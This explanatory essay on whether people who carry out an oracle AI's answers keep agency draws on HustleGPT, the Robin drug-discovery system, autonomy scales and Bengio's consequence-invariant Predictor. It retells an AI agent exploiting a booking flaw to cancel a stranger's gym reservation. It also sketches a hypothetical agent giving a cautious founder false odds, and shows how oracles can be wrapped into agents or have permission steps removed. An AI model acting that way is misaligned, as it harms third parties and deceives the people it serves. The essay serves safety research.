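# When people carry out an AI's answers: operators, oracles and where the agency lies

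## How a person and a question-answering system form a loop

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People decide what to do with those answers. Researchers have long discussed oracles as a safer alternative to AI systems that act for themselves. It is harder to judge whether they are safer when a person asks an oracle what to do, does it, reports the result and asks again. The person and the oracle are then pursuing a goal together, and it is not obvious which of them should be called the agent.

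### HustleGPT

One small example contains every part of the loop. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled its language model GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall began a conversation with it by assigning roles. GPT-4 was to be HustleGPT, an entrepreneur with $100 whose only goal was to make as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, legally. Fall was to be its "human counterpart" and its liaison to the physical world. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) prints the whole prompt, in which Fall promises "I will do everything you say" and agrees to keep the model up to date on the cash total. In an interview for Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), Fall said he wanted to "put the robot in charge and act as its servant".

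GPT-4 first planned an affiliate marketing site about sustainable living, which would earn commission by sending readers to other companies' products. Fall's running Twitter thread (Fall, 2023) shows how literally he took the job. GPT-4's first suggested domain name cost too much, so they settled on GreenGadgetGuru.com for $8.16. GPT-4 then wrote a prompt for the image generator DALL-E to make a logo. Fall, a branding designer, thought this was a bad idea but didn't say so. He pasted the prompt in word for word and redrew the result as faithfully as he could. GPT-4 also designed the site's layout, including a five-column grid of product categories, and wrote the first article, on kitchen gadgets. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, on day one GPT-4 also instructed him to spend $40 on advertising.

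Strangers then began offering money, and Fall let GPT-4 handle those offers too. According to Mercury, it accepted, declined or negotiated each one; one follower got 4% of the revenue for $100. On the second day Fall raised the target to $100,000 in cash. His post, quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed*, gave the new plan as hiring writers, looking into dropshipping (selling goods that a supplier sends straight to the customer) and developing a software product. When CNN asked for an interview, Fall asked GPT-4 what to say, and the answer was to use the airtime to recruit a web designer and a writer.

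The project faded within weeks. By 22 March it had taken in $130, mostly from promoted tweets, and had sold nothing. Updates slowed, and on 12 April Fall announced that his other work would come first. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business*, describes a site whose product categories all showed the same green shirt, with placeholder text where articles should have been. A few months later the address returned an error. Mercury reports that Fall stopped taking funding once he had $1,378.84, but Windows Central and Harrison Dupré put the total near $7,700, and Harrison Dupré could not establish whether that money ever went into the business.

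The case is worth keeping for its division of labour, which Fall wrote down in advance and mostly stuck to. It doesn't show what AI can do now, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Even at the time it was a poor test of a business, since most of the money came from people who had read about the experiment.

### Who did which step

An agent is a system that observes, models, forecasts, chooses by expected results and acts, and then goes round again. The description comes from Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, which sets out five steps:

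1. The agent observes reality.
2. It uses its observations to build a model of reality.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies (a policy being a strategy for acting).
4. It chooses among the policies by how much it values their consequences.
5. It carries out the policy it has chosen.

Afterwards it observes what happened, updates the model and considers new policies. Yudkowsky was interested in programs that might do some of these things but not others. An oracle that draws up plans does not carry them out, so something else has to serve as the actuator, which turns an output into a change in the world. The actuator in a robot is a motor, and in HustleGPT it was Fall. He was also the operator, the person who asks the questions, acts on the answers or reports what happened.

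| Step | GPT-4 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Received only what Fall typed | Saw the prices, the offers and the bank balance, and passed some of this on |
| Model | Drew on its training and on the conversation so far | Had his own knowledge of design and business, and tried not to use it |
| Forecast | Produced plans; how far it weighed their effects is unclear | Expected the logo to turn out badly, and went ahead |
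| Choose | Picked the product, the layout and the terms for investors | Set the goal, raised it on the second day, and decided what to ask |
| Act | Produced text | Bought the domain, built the site, published it |
| Observe again | Received the new cash total | Reported it |

The forecasting row is the least certain. Yudkowsky notes that a system built to imitate people would not need to forecast consequences or choose actions based on them; it would try to produce whatever the person would have produced. GPT-4 learned largely by predicting human text, and an affiliate site about green products is the kind of thing a person writing about side businesses might suggest. We can't tell from a chat transcript whether the plan came from imitation, but if it did, GPT-4 did less of the forecasting and choosing than the table suggests.

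The person and the system also share the choosing. Yudkowsky's fourth step needs some measure of what counts as a good result, and Fall supplied it, then changed it a day later. He told Mercury that his biggest contribution was asking GPT-4 to run the project at all, and that knowing the building blocks of a new business helped him know what to ask. Fall therefore kept some control, even though he had told GPT-4, "I will do everything you say."

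The division of steps would be different with a predictor, an oracle whose answers are probabilities or forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the probability of a statement *y* given a context *x*. Fall could have asked such a system how likely the site was to earn $1,000 in a month if he bought the advertisements, and how likely if he did not. The machine would then clearly have done the forecasting, while Fall made the choice. Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor that has no preference about the effects of its predictions, but they acknowledge that achieving this would not stop anyone from making it part of an agentic system. Their safety argument does not cover what people build on top of it.

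Agency also comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper that lays out the research plan behind this design, describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, its term for the range of actions open to a system. In the paper's example, someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. GPT-4 had very few in a chat window. Fall's offer added the use of a bank card and a web browser, and soon led to an appearance on CNN.

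### One answer, many answers, and answers with reports

Consulting an oracle doesn't always create a loop. Someone who asks for a domain name, registers it and never comes back gives the oracle no chance to improve a bad answer. Even a single answer has effects, though. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that once somebody acts on an oracle's output, the output becomes one of the causes of the events it describes, and that people consult oracles because they want the answer to influence them. For example, a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed may work harder or less hard depending on the answer.

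If the person returns every morning with a new question but never reports how the last instruction turned out, the system's advice cannot take account of events. Fall's bookkeeping shows how far off that advice could be. He started with $100 and spent $8.16 on the domain and $28 on hosting, and GPT-4 had also told him to put $40 into advertising. A system with only these figures would have planned the next day around a balance of $23.84. The balance in Fall's thread was $163.84, because an investor had sent $100 and Fall had apparently not yet spent the $40.

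Reporting the balance repairs this. Closing the loop means acting on an answer and giving the system the result before asking again. The difference is easy to write down. Let *g* be the goal, *a*ₜ the answer on day *t*, *o*ₜ the report of what followed, and *f* the model that produces the answers. When the operator asks repeatedly without reporting,

*a*ₜ = *f*(*g*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

and when the operator reports each time,

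*a*ₜ = *f*(*g*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

Only the *o* terms in these formulas carry information about what happens in the world. Without them, the model can still find mistakes in its own arithmetic, but it cannot distinguish a plan that worked from one that failed, however capable *f* is. So only the closed loop, which includes these terms, can correct errors that appear when someone carries out a plan.

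*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns of the same step, in which bad actors with military or economic purposes could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow. Fall did this half as a joke, which suggests that it takes neither malice nor much skill. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) explains in computer science terms that access to an environment can make the use of an oracle an adaptive process, in which the system inspects the current state, acts, verifies the outcome and repeats. GPT-4 had this access only through Fall, who typed messages to it.

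None of this requires further training. Fall's reports changed the text GPT-4 was working from and left the model as it was. So a design like that of Bengio and colleagues keeps the consequences of a Predictor's answers from serving as a reward in training, but it does not by itself stop a person from reporting them in the next question.

In practice, asking and reporting overlap. Someone who asks "What would be a cheaper name?" is also reporting that the last one cost too much. Reports can also be selective. Fall reported the cash total but not his opinion of the logo, so the loop covered money but not design. The system also has to retain what it learns. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more recent and more automated experiment, a Stockholm café where an AI agent called Mona orders the supplies and sends the staff instructions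 over Slack. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the café, suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The café was still not making a profit in November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

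### Whose agency it is

Goal-directed agents are usually considered dangerous because they want to change the world to suit their goals. Heitzig describes the hope behind oracles as the idea that a system confined to stating its beliefs would never develop that desire. But when an operator carries out the system's answers, the two form a closed loop that does change the world, with the operator's full cooperation, even if the only result is an unfinished website. Whether the person's presence keeps the agency human affects how much protection we should expect from the operator's power to refuse.

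One view is that the person remains the agent and the oracle is a tool, which figured in a 2012 debate over whether developers should build advanced AI as tools or as agents. Another is that the planner is the agent and the person only carries out its plans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view when it says that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. A third view is that the person and the model are the agent together, since in a case like HustleGPT neither goes through all five steps alone.

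## The separate jobs an operator does

Each of these views includes an assumption about what the person contributes, which the usual phrase, "a human in the loop", doesn't specify. An operator may do all or hardly any of nine jobs: setting the goal, wording the question, choosing among answers, checking the chosen answer, authorising it, carrying it out, observing and reporting what happened, keeping the record between questions, and stopping.

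Robin, a system for drug research built by the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, shows how much the phrase can leave out. In May 2025 FutureHouse announced that Robin had identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that people ran the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The work appeared in *Nature* a year later, and a press summary from Nature Asia reported the team's assurance that a scientist would always be in the loop. The two descriptions are compatible, since a technician who follows instructions is also in the loop. But the preprint behind the announcement, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes who did what and shows that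 the scientists did more than the announcement suggests.

### Nine jobs in one laboratory

The scientists set the goal by giving Robin the name of a disease. Robin then reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, and chose to focus on helping certain cells behind the retina engulf debris. A person can therefore set the goal and let the machine decide nearly everything about what to pursue on the way to it. This is normal for now. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people specify most AI systems' goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. Whoever sets the goal decides what counts as success. If a machine set the goal too, the operator's other work would serve an aim that no person had chosen.

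Choosing how to word a question is a less obvious form of control. When results came in, a scientist uploaded the data with a prompt naming the analysis to run, such as "flow cytometry", a technique for measuring cells one by one. Ghareeb and colleagues concede that Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, relies heavily on experts' prompts for reliable results. The wording also limits the answers, since asking which existing drug to try rules out surgery. When a machine writes the questions, the person may never learn which ones it left out.

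Someone who chooses among an AI's answers can pick only from those it lists. Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in a tournament, with a second language model comparing them two at a time. The scientists took the top five, so in practice the ranking determined their choice. The ranking partly reflected human judgement, because experts had first compared candidates themselves and a third model had turned their verdicts into instructions for the judging model. On average, 7.25 of the judging model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. When shown the same pair again, the judging model picked the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. But when the choice is handed over, preferences collected once are applied to every later case, including those where the experts would have changed their minds.

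Robin's headline result shows the value of checking most clearly. Finch calculated that cells treated with ripasudil engulfed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. A scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75 times. Both figures show an increase, but the first is more than four times the second, and the preprint doesn't explain the gap. It describes the two methods as similar, except that the human analysis corrected for background signal, which was minimal. Without the scientist's analysis, which many operators could not have done, readers would have had only the larger figure.

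Authorising is a separate job from checking, because people can approve what they haven't examined. Robin needed no formal approval step, since nothing happened in the laboratory unless a scientist did it. Approval matters more when the machine can act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that can earn revenue by itself with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval, and argues that the two carry similar risks. Authorising gives people real control only if they sometimes refuse, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

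The scientists made several decisions even while carrying out the plan, because Robin produced outlines rather than exact protocols. It suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because they had those available. Where the literature gave several doses of a drug, they used the highest. Either decision could have affected which drug performed best. FutureHouse wants later versions to write protocols that need little human translation, which would remove most of this discretion and leave people with manual work such as pipetting. Replacing the people with robots would also remove operators who can refuse to carry out the plan.

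The scientists ran the instruments and uploaded the readings, so all of Robin's information about how its drugs performed came through them. An operator can leave things out of a report, as Fall did with his opinion of GPT-4's logo, or notice a spoiled sample before uploading its readings. Connecting the instrument directly to the model would be faster, but the operator could no longer withhold a result and would have much less reason to look at it.

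Robin did most of the record-keeping. Finch's conclusions varied between runs even on identical data, so Robin could run an analysis ten times, merge the results into a consensus and condense that into findings for its next round of proposals. The record determines which past events can influence the next answer. The scientists still had the raw data if the condensed version left out something important. At the Stockholm café, an employee with a stock list might have caught Mona's order for 3,000 rubber gloves.

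The cycle continued until a person was satisfied with a drug candidate. People also stop a loop because it is going wrong, and that takes different information. The results show when a drug is disappointing, but a harmful side effect may appear somewhere that nobody asked the system to measure. A machine that decides when to stop could finish at the first result that fits the wording of the goal, or keep spending long after a person would have given up.

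### Scales and roles

Engineers were classifying divisions of labour like this long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of companies' in-house AI agents, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale its best-known form. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. Afterwards it always informs the person at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only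 if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues applied such levels separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Robin would score high on analysis and near the bottom on carrying out decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them. For example, the scientist who re-analysed Finch's data was doing a checking job that existed only because a machine had done the first analysis.

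HustleGPT shows a limit of the scale, which measures what a machine may do without a person. GPT-4 could make suggestions but not act, so it reached about level 4 for decisions, lower than a program that acts only with approval. Fall had promised to do everything it said, but an obedient person doesn't raise the score, even when the obedience has much the same effect as automation.

Feng and colleagues base their autonomy scale on the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, they give one agent the same request at each of five levels, without changing its model or tools. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT.

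- As an *operator*, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
- As a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's draft plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over or edit its work directly.
- As an *approver*, the user sees the plan but isn't asked about it, and hears from the agent only when it needs a password, say, or a sign-off on the report's format.
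- As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly than discussions of oracles usually do. Fall asked the questions and acted on the answers, but he left the planning to GPT-4, so he would not count as an operator in their sense. He wasn't an observer either, because GPT-4 could do nothing without him. Other labels, such as "consultant", also vary in meaning. For Feng and colleagues, the user is a consultant when the agent leads and calls on the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also covers a scale on which the AI is the consultant, contributing only when a person calls on it.

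A single scale also suggests that the jobs pass to the machine in a fixed order. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler starts from the jobs instead and proposes keeping them separate. People prompt models with goals, and the models generate many different plans. Independent critics help choose a plan, other agents carry it out in small steps with budgets and deadlines, and separate monitors guide revisions. The hope is that a planner with bad intentions would have to get its plan past critics that don't share them, and then rely on others to carry it out. Robin already had some of this structure. One company's model proposed drugs, another company's model judged them, and people did the experiments.

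Drexler says that the model describes roles, and that large, highly capable AI systems could in principle fill any or all of them. So separating the roles doesn't guarantee people any particular job. A March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, is more definite and makes choice "a human function", supported by AI that evaluates and explains the options. One commenter on the original post doubted that mostly well-behaved parts would produce a well-behaved whole, since every part would be under pressure to obtain a larger budget. Separating the jobs makes it easier to see who proposed what, but it doesn't answer that objection.

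The people in the following four arrangements could all be called humans in the loop. The last two columns use Feng and colleagues' levels.

| Job | Fall, HustleGPT | Scientists, Robin | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word the questions | Yes | Disease name and analysis prompts | First request only | First request only |
| Choose among answers | Rarely | Took the top of a ranked list | Only when rejecting a proposal | No |
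| Check | Kept doubts to himself | Repeated the analysis | What the agent submits | Can read the logs |
| Authorise | Promised in advance | By doing the work | Selected actions | No |
| Carry out | Yes | Laboratory work | No | No |
| Observe and report | Yes | Yes | Supplies missing information | No |
| Keep the record | Shared with the chat | Raw data | No | No |
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Can refuse a step | Off-switch |

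### How much a person's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how a person's answers can affect the outcome. It borrows the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and ask an outside source a question. Here the person is the oracle and the machine asks the questions, whereas in AI safety the oracle is usually the AI.

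A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, leaving aside the option of halting. If a program asks for an opinion and then ignores it, that is not a real query. Let *x* be the input, *h* the machine's computation and *f* the person's answers. The three main arrangements are then:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the output is *h*(*x*), or nothing if the person halts the process. There are no real queries.
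- **Endpoint action:** the output is *f*(*h*(*x*)). The machine asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the result. Computability theorists call this a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks *q*₁ = *h*₁(*x*), receives *a*₁ = *f*(*q*₁), uses it to compute *q*₂ = *h*₂(*x*, *a*₁), and so on, with no limit on the number of questions fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

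A route planner that offers the driver one route, to take or leave, is an example of trivial monitoring. The person risks being blamed for a process they could barely influence. Chiodo and colleagues put Uber's fatal self-driving crash of March 2018 in this class. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the employee at the wheel. Its software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. Criminal liability fell on the driver and not on Uber. The classification is a little loose, since a driver who steers does more than halt a program, but this hardly mattered with only 0.2 seconds to react.

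In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes, labelled fastest or most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. Responsibility is easier to assign because an identifiable person made a specific choice. But that person sees only the finished options and may not know how the machine produced them. The person's choice can also become merely nominal. Chiodo and colleagues cite the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, whose system nominally left a decision to a person. The courts treated this as trivial monitoring, so it fell under the European data protection rule against solely automated decisions.

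In involved interaction, the driver might say "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, then what the driver needs to bring, then who else is coming, basing each question on the earlier answers, and it may recommend a train or a different weekend. Chiodo and colleagues favour this arrangement because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. They acknowledge that the more the two exchange, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a failure, and they consider this drawback unavoidable. They suggest British asbestos cases as a possible model for the courts. In those cases, workers had developed mesothelioma after exposure under several employers. Nobody could show which employer had caused the disease, so the court divided liability according to each one's share of the exposure.

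The mathematics does not account for human limits or for whether an answer involves any judgement. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are nearly equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, but nobody can read over a million routes. Chiodo and colleagues note that a machine could pose real queries as trivial as "What is 1+1?". By their definition, Fall was in an involved interaction because the balances he typed in changed what GPT-4 proposed next, even though a link to his bank account could have supplied the same numbers.

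Robin's scientists were also in an involved interaction, and they used judgement. If ripasudil fails in patients, the mistake might lie in Robin's reading of the literature, the judge's ranking, the scientists' choice of beads or Finch's 7.5-fold estimate. A complete log would show who was responsible for each step, but it might not show which step caused the failure.

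## The view that the person remains the agent

On one view, an operator can hand over most of these jobs and still be the only agent involved. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed a version of this view in 2011 while assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He debated it by phone and email with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who valued the group's work. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) reproduces the exchange in edited form.

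### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky reasoned that anyone who could design a computer to calculate the effects of different actions could also design it to report those effects and not act on them. He pictured something like Google Maps. The user enters a destination, gets a route and a map, and can rule out a road or change the destination before setting off. The program doesn't drive the car. To show how a general intelligence could work the same way, he sent Tallinn a few lines of code, which run roughly as follows:

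```
goal = interpret(what the user typed)
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
    remember this action if it beats the best score so far
report(best action)
```

The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the program runs. Only `predict` has to do something that people and computers of the time could not. The last line makes the program a tool, since an agent could run the same search but end with `execute(best action)`.

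Karnofsky expected `report` to break the action into its parts and show what to expect at different times and under different assumptions, so that the user could judge the plan before following it. Fall had asked GPT-4 for instructions, which on their own give a person much less to judge.

A recent incident shows why that last line can matter. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell an ABC News story about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the flaw by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. He immediately told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't restore the booking. If the program had ended in `report`, he would have read that he could gain a place by cancelling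 a stranger's reservation, and he would have decided whether to do it.

Karnofsky published the argument in 2012 in a long critique of the Institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, in which he adds that a tool doesn't want anything. Google Maps has no stake in whether the driver takes its route, so it has no reason to trick anyone. He contrasted this with the oracles the Institute usually discussed, which had goals of their own and either sat in a box or were carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool is an oracle in the broader sense that it only answers questions. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

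Karnofsky also answered objections he had already heard. One was that a capable AI would need to collect data, which is itself a way of acting. He replied that a tool could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more, explaining why, and that people could drop particular review steps once experience showed this was safe. Another was that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He suggested running a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement to produce a better tool. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Institute, replied later that year that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle either.

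Tallinn objected that the arrangement is unstable because someone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that queried it repeatedly in pursuit of a measurable goal. His example was a program that kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, although he had earlier written that hooking up Google Maps to drive a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was more worried about people who would deliberately use the tool to gain control of the world. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from others. Karnofsky and Tallinn therefore agreed that the tool could be very dangerous, and Karnofsky's reason was that it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Treating the person as the agent establishes who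 is responsible but doesn't make the arrangement safe.

The argument works best for software whose programmers wrote scoring and reporting as separate steps, as in Karnofsky's examples. He allowed that some routes to general AI, such as a "black box" emulation of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Large language models seem closer to that exception than to Google Maps. Developers can stop a model from acting by giving it no access to anything, but they can't point to the line of code where it scores the options, or confirm that only the user's goal affects the score.

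### Stopping at oracles

Even if oracles are safe, companies have a reason to build agents, which can do more and work faster. Some critics concluded that an agreement to build only oracles would be too hard to keep. Steven Byrnes (2019) concluded nearly the opposite in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He expected that a more powerful and less safe design would always be available, so people would have to agree to stop somewhere, and he thought it would be easier to stop at oracles than at agents.

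One of Byrnes's reasons was a technical barrier. Suppose a laboratory has built an agent that asks permission before doing anything drastic. A rogue employee might only have to remove the permission step. Turning an oracle into an agent would take the same employee more work, because an oracle has no machinery for acting. He guessed that the barrier was "probably not that high", and said its height would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it.

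His other reason was that outside auditors could check a simple rule. They have some chance of verifying that an AI does nothing except "output pixels onto a screen", but it is much harder to say how restrained an agent must be to count as restrained. When a commenter asked about a voice assistant that could call a hospital on request, Byrnes said it would be an agent. A different commenter doubted that companies would keep to the rule, since a company that had profited from each earlier upgrade would insist that the next one was still allowed, and warned that people might stay technically in the loop without making much difference.

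Byrnes marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The post also assumes that someone has already built an oracle that gives honest, non-manipulative answers. Turning a language model into an agent has proved easy. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and passes its outputs on, can turn a text-producing model into something like Mona, the café manager. The argument still holds as a comparison, because with an oracle somebody has to write that code or do the work by hand, and either one gives other people a chance to object.

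### Whether the answer depends on the operator

Neither Karnofsky nor Byrnes gives a way to tell whether a system that only produces text is steering its user. A forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* produced a test. One commenter wrote that if you act on a system's advice in any way, the system is an agent. Another replied that agency depends on how people train a system, not on how they use it.

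The explanation starts from what makes powerful agents worrying. Their outputs are the ones that will bring about certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. So if people plan to respond differently, the outputs have to be different too. An oracle's outputs depend on a criterion, something like truth, that has nothing to do with what anyone will do next. In symbols, let *r* be the operator's way of responding and *W*(*a*, *r*) what happens after answer *a*. An agent that rates outcomes by *U* gives the answer

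*a*\*(*r*) = argmaxₐ *U*(*W*(*a*, *r*)),

and an oracle that rates answers by their accuracy *T* gives

*a*\* = argmaxₐ *T*(*a*).

Only the agent's formula contains *r*. Suppose that an advertisement has a 20% chance of paying for itself. An accurate oracle gives that figure both to a gambler, who would buy the advertisement even if the chance were 10%, and to a cautious founder, who wants better than even odds. A system trying to get the advertisement bought could give the gambler the true figure, but it would have to give the founder a false one, such as 60%.

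This seems to me the best argument that the person remains in charge. If the answers don't adapt to the operator's reluctance, the cautious founder can keep her money by refusing. An agent would plan around her reluctance.

The test has limits, some of which its proposer acknowledged. It excludes self-fulfilling forecasts, whose truth depends on how people respond. The proposer also accepted that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by putting it in a feedback loop. The proposer thought the loop could in principle be as dangerous as long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of long sequences of actions. Asking for a plan seemed much less worrying to the proposer, but another participant found this only plausible.

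A critic of the paper raised the harder case of a classifier trained to sort chess moves by quality. The paper counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, but it doesn't count a classifier, a system that sorts things into categories. The critic pointed out that this classifier would be easy to train and would become a player as soon as somebody called its outputs "moves". By the selection test, it is an oracle, since it would give the same ratings to someone who intended to play the worst move every time. But a beginner who always plays its top-rated move could beat strong opponents, and the skill would be the classifier's. The test therefore shows little about what the classifier and its user can do together, though it does show that the classifier won't resist its user.

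In reply, a defender of the paper's general approach described a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years. It would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Today's language models are far from that end, because their reinforcement learning rewards outcomes over shorter periods and with less contact with the outside world. At the other end, training scores the outputs themselves and ignores what they cause. The defender thought an agent was much less likely to emerge there, but that one still could if, for example, developers trained a model to copy the outputs of a system from the dangerous end. A chess classifier that learned from a champion program's verdicts is arguably such a case. The defender also allowed that a scaffold might turn a system from the safer end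 into an agent, but thought it important that people can choose not to add one.

The critic accepted the spectrum but thought that people could easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident. A consistent route from the oracle's outputs to the world is enough, even without feedback. The critic wrote that people can choose to create an agent but may not find it easy to avoid creating one. Another participant gave the example of someone who asks an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installs it. The critic's point is hard to dismiss because it can be true even of an oracle that passes the selection test.

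A further comment was that if training at the safer end takes more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency the method was meant to avoid. The commenter thought it might take experiments to settle this.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The selection test assumes an oracle whose answers depend only on the truth, but such an oracle still has to be built. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that does not consider the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knows how to make training favour it. Bengio and colleagues propose a method in their design for Scientist AI, which changes the data, the training and where any agency is located.

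An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and Bengio and colleagues think it may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in the process. Scientist AI would store most text as a record that somebody said something. For example, its data might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor would use the rest of the data to estimate the probability of the claim separately. The system would store only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements as facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that people could ask such a system what is true, whereas an ordinary model gives them what a person would say.

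The training target is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign to each statement, given a fixed dataset and a prior (its starting probabilities). Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out even releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. Developers may retrain on a new dataset that includes later events, but only if those events are treated as ordinary observations. According to Lu and Bengio, the Predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change doesn't improve its score.

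Bengio and colleagues also define this mathematically. They imagine swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past alone. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart in exactly the same way. Their example is a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Between 25% and 75%, the chance of moving up is whatever the Predictor announces, so accuracy alone would not stop it from steering the counter. Let *b*(*z*) be the announced chance of moving up from position *z*, minus one half. If the Predictor itself respects the symmetry between up and down, then

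*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

To steer the counter to +5 from every position, the Predictor would have to push upwards at both 3 and −3, which the equation rules out. Bengio and colleagues point out that the equation still allows it to steer towards zero. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors.

Any agency goes into a scaffold that people can read and audit. The scaffold might propose installing a software patch and query the Predictor for how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm with and without it. If the answer would raise that risk by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. The system as a whole therefore takes consequences into account, but it does so through a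 written rule.

### The safety bound and what it leaves out

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem is

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

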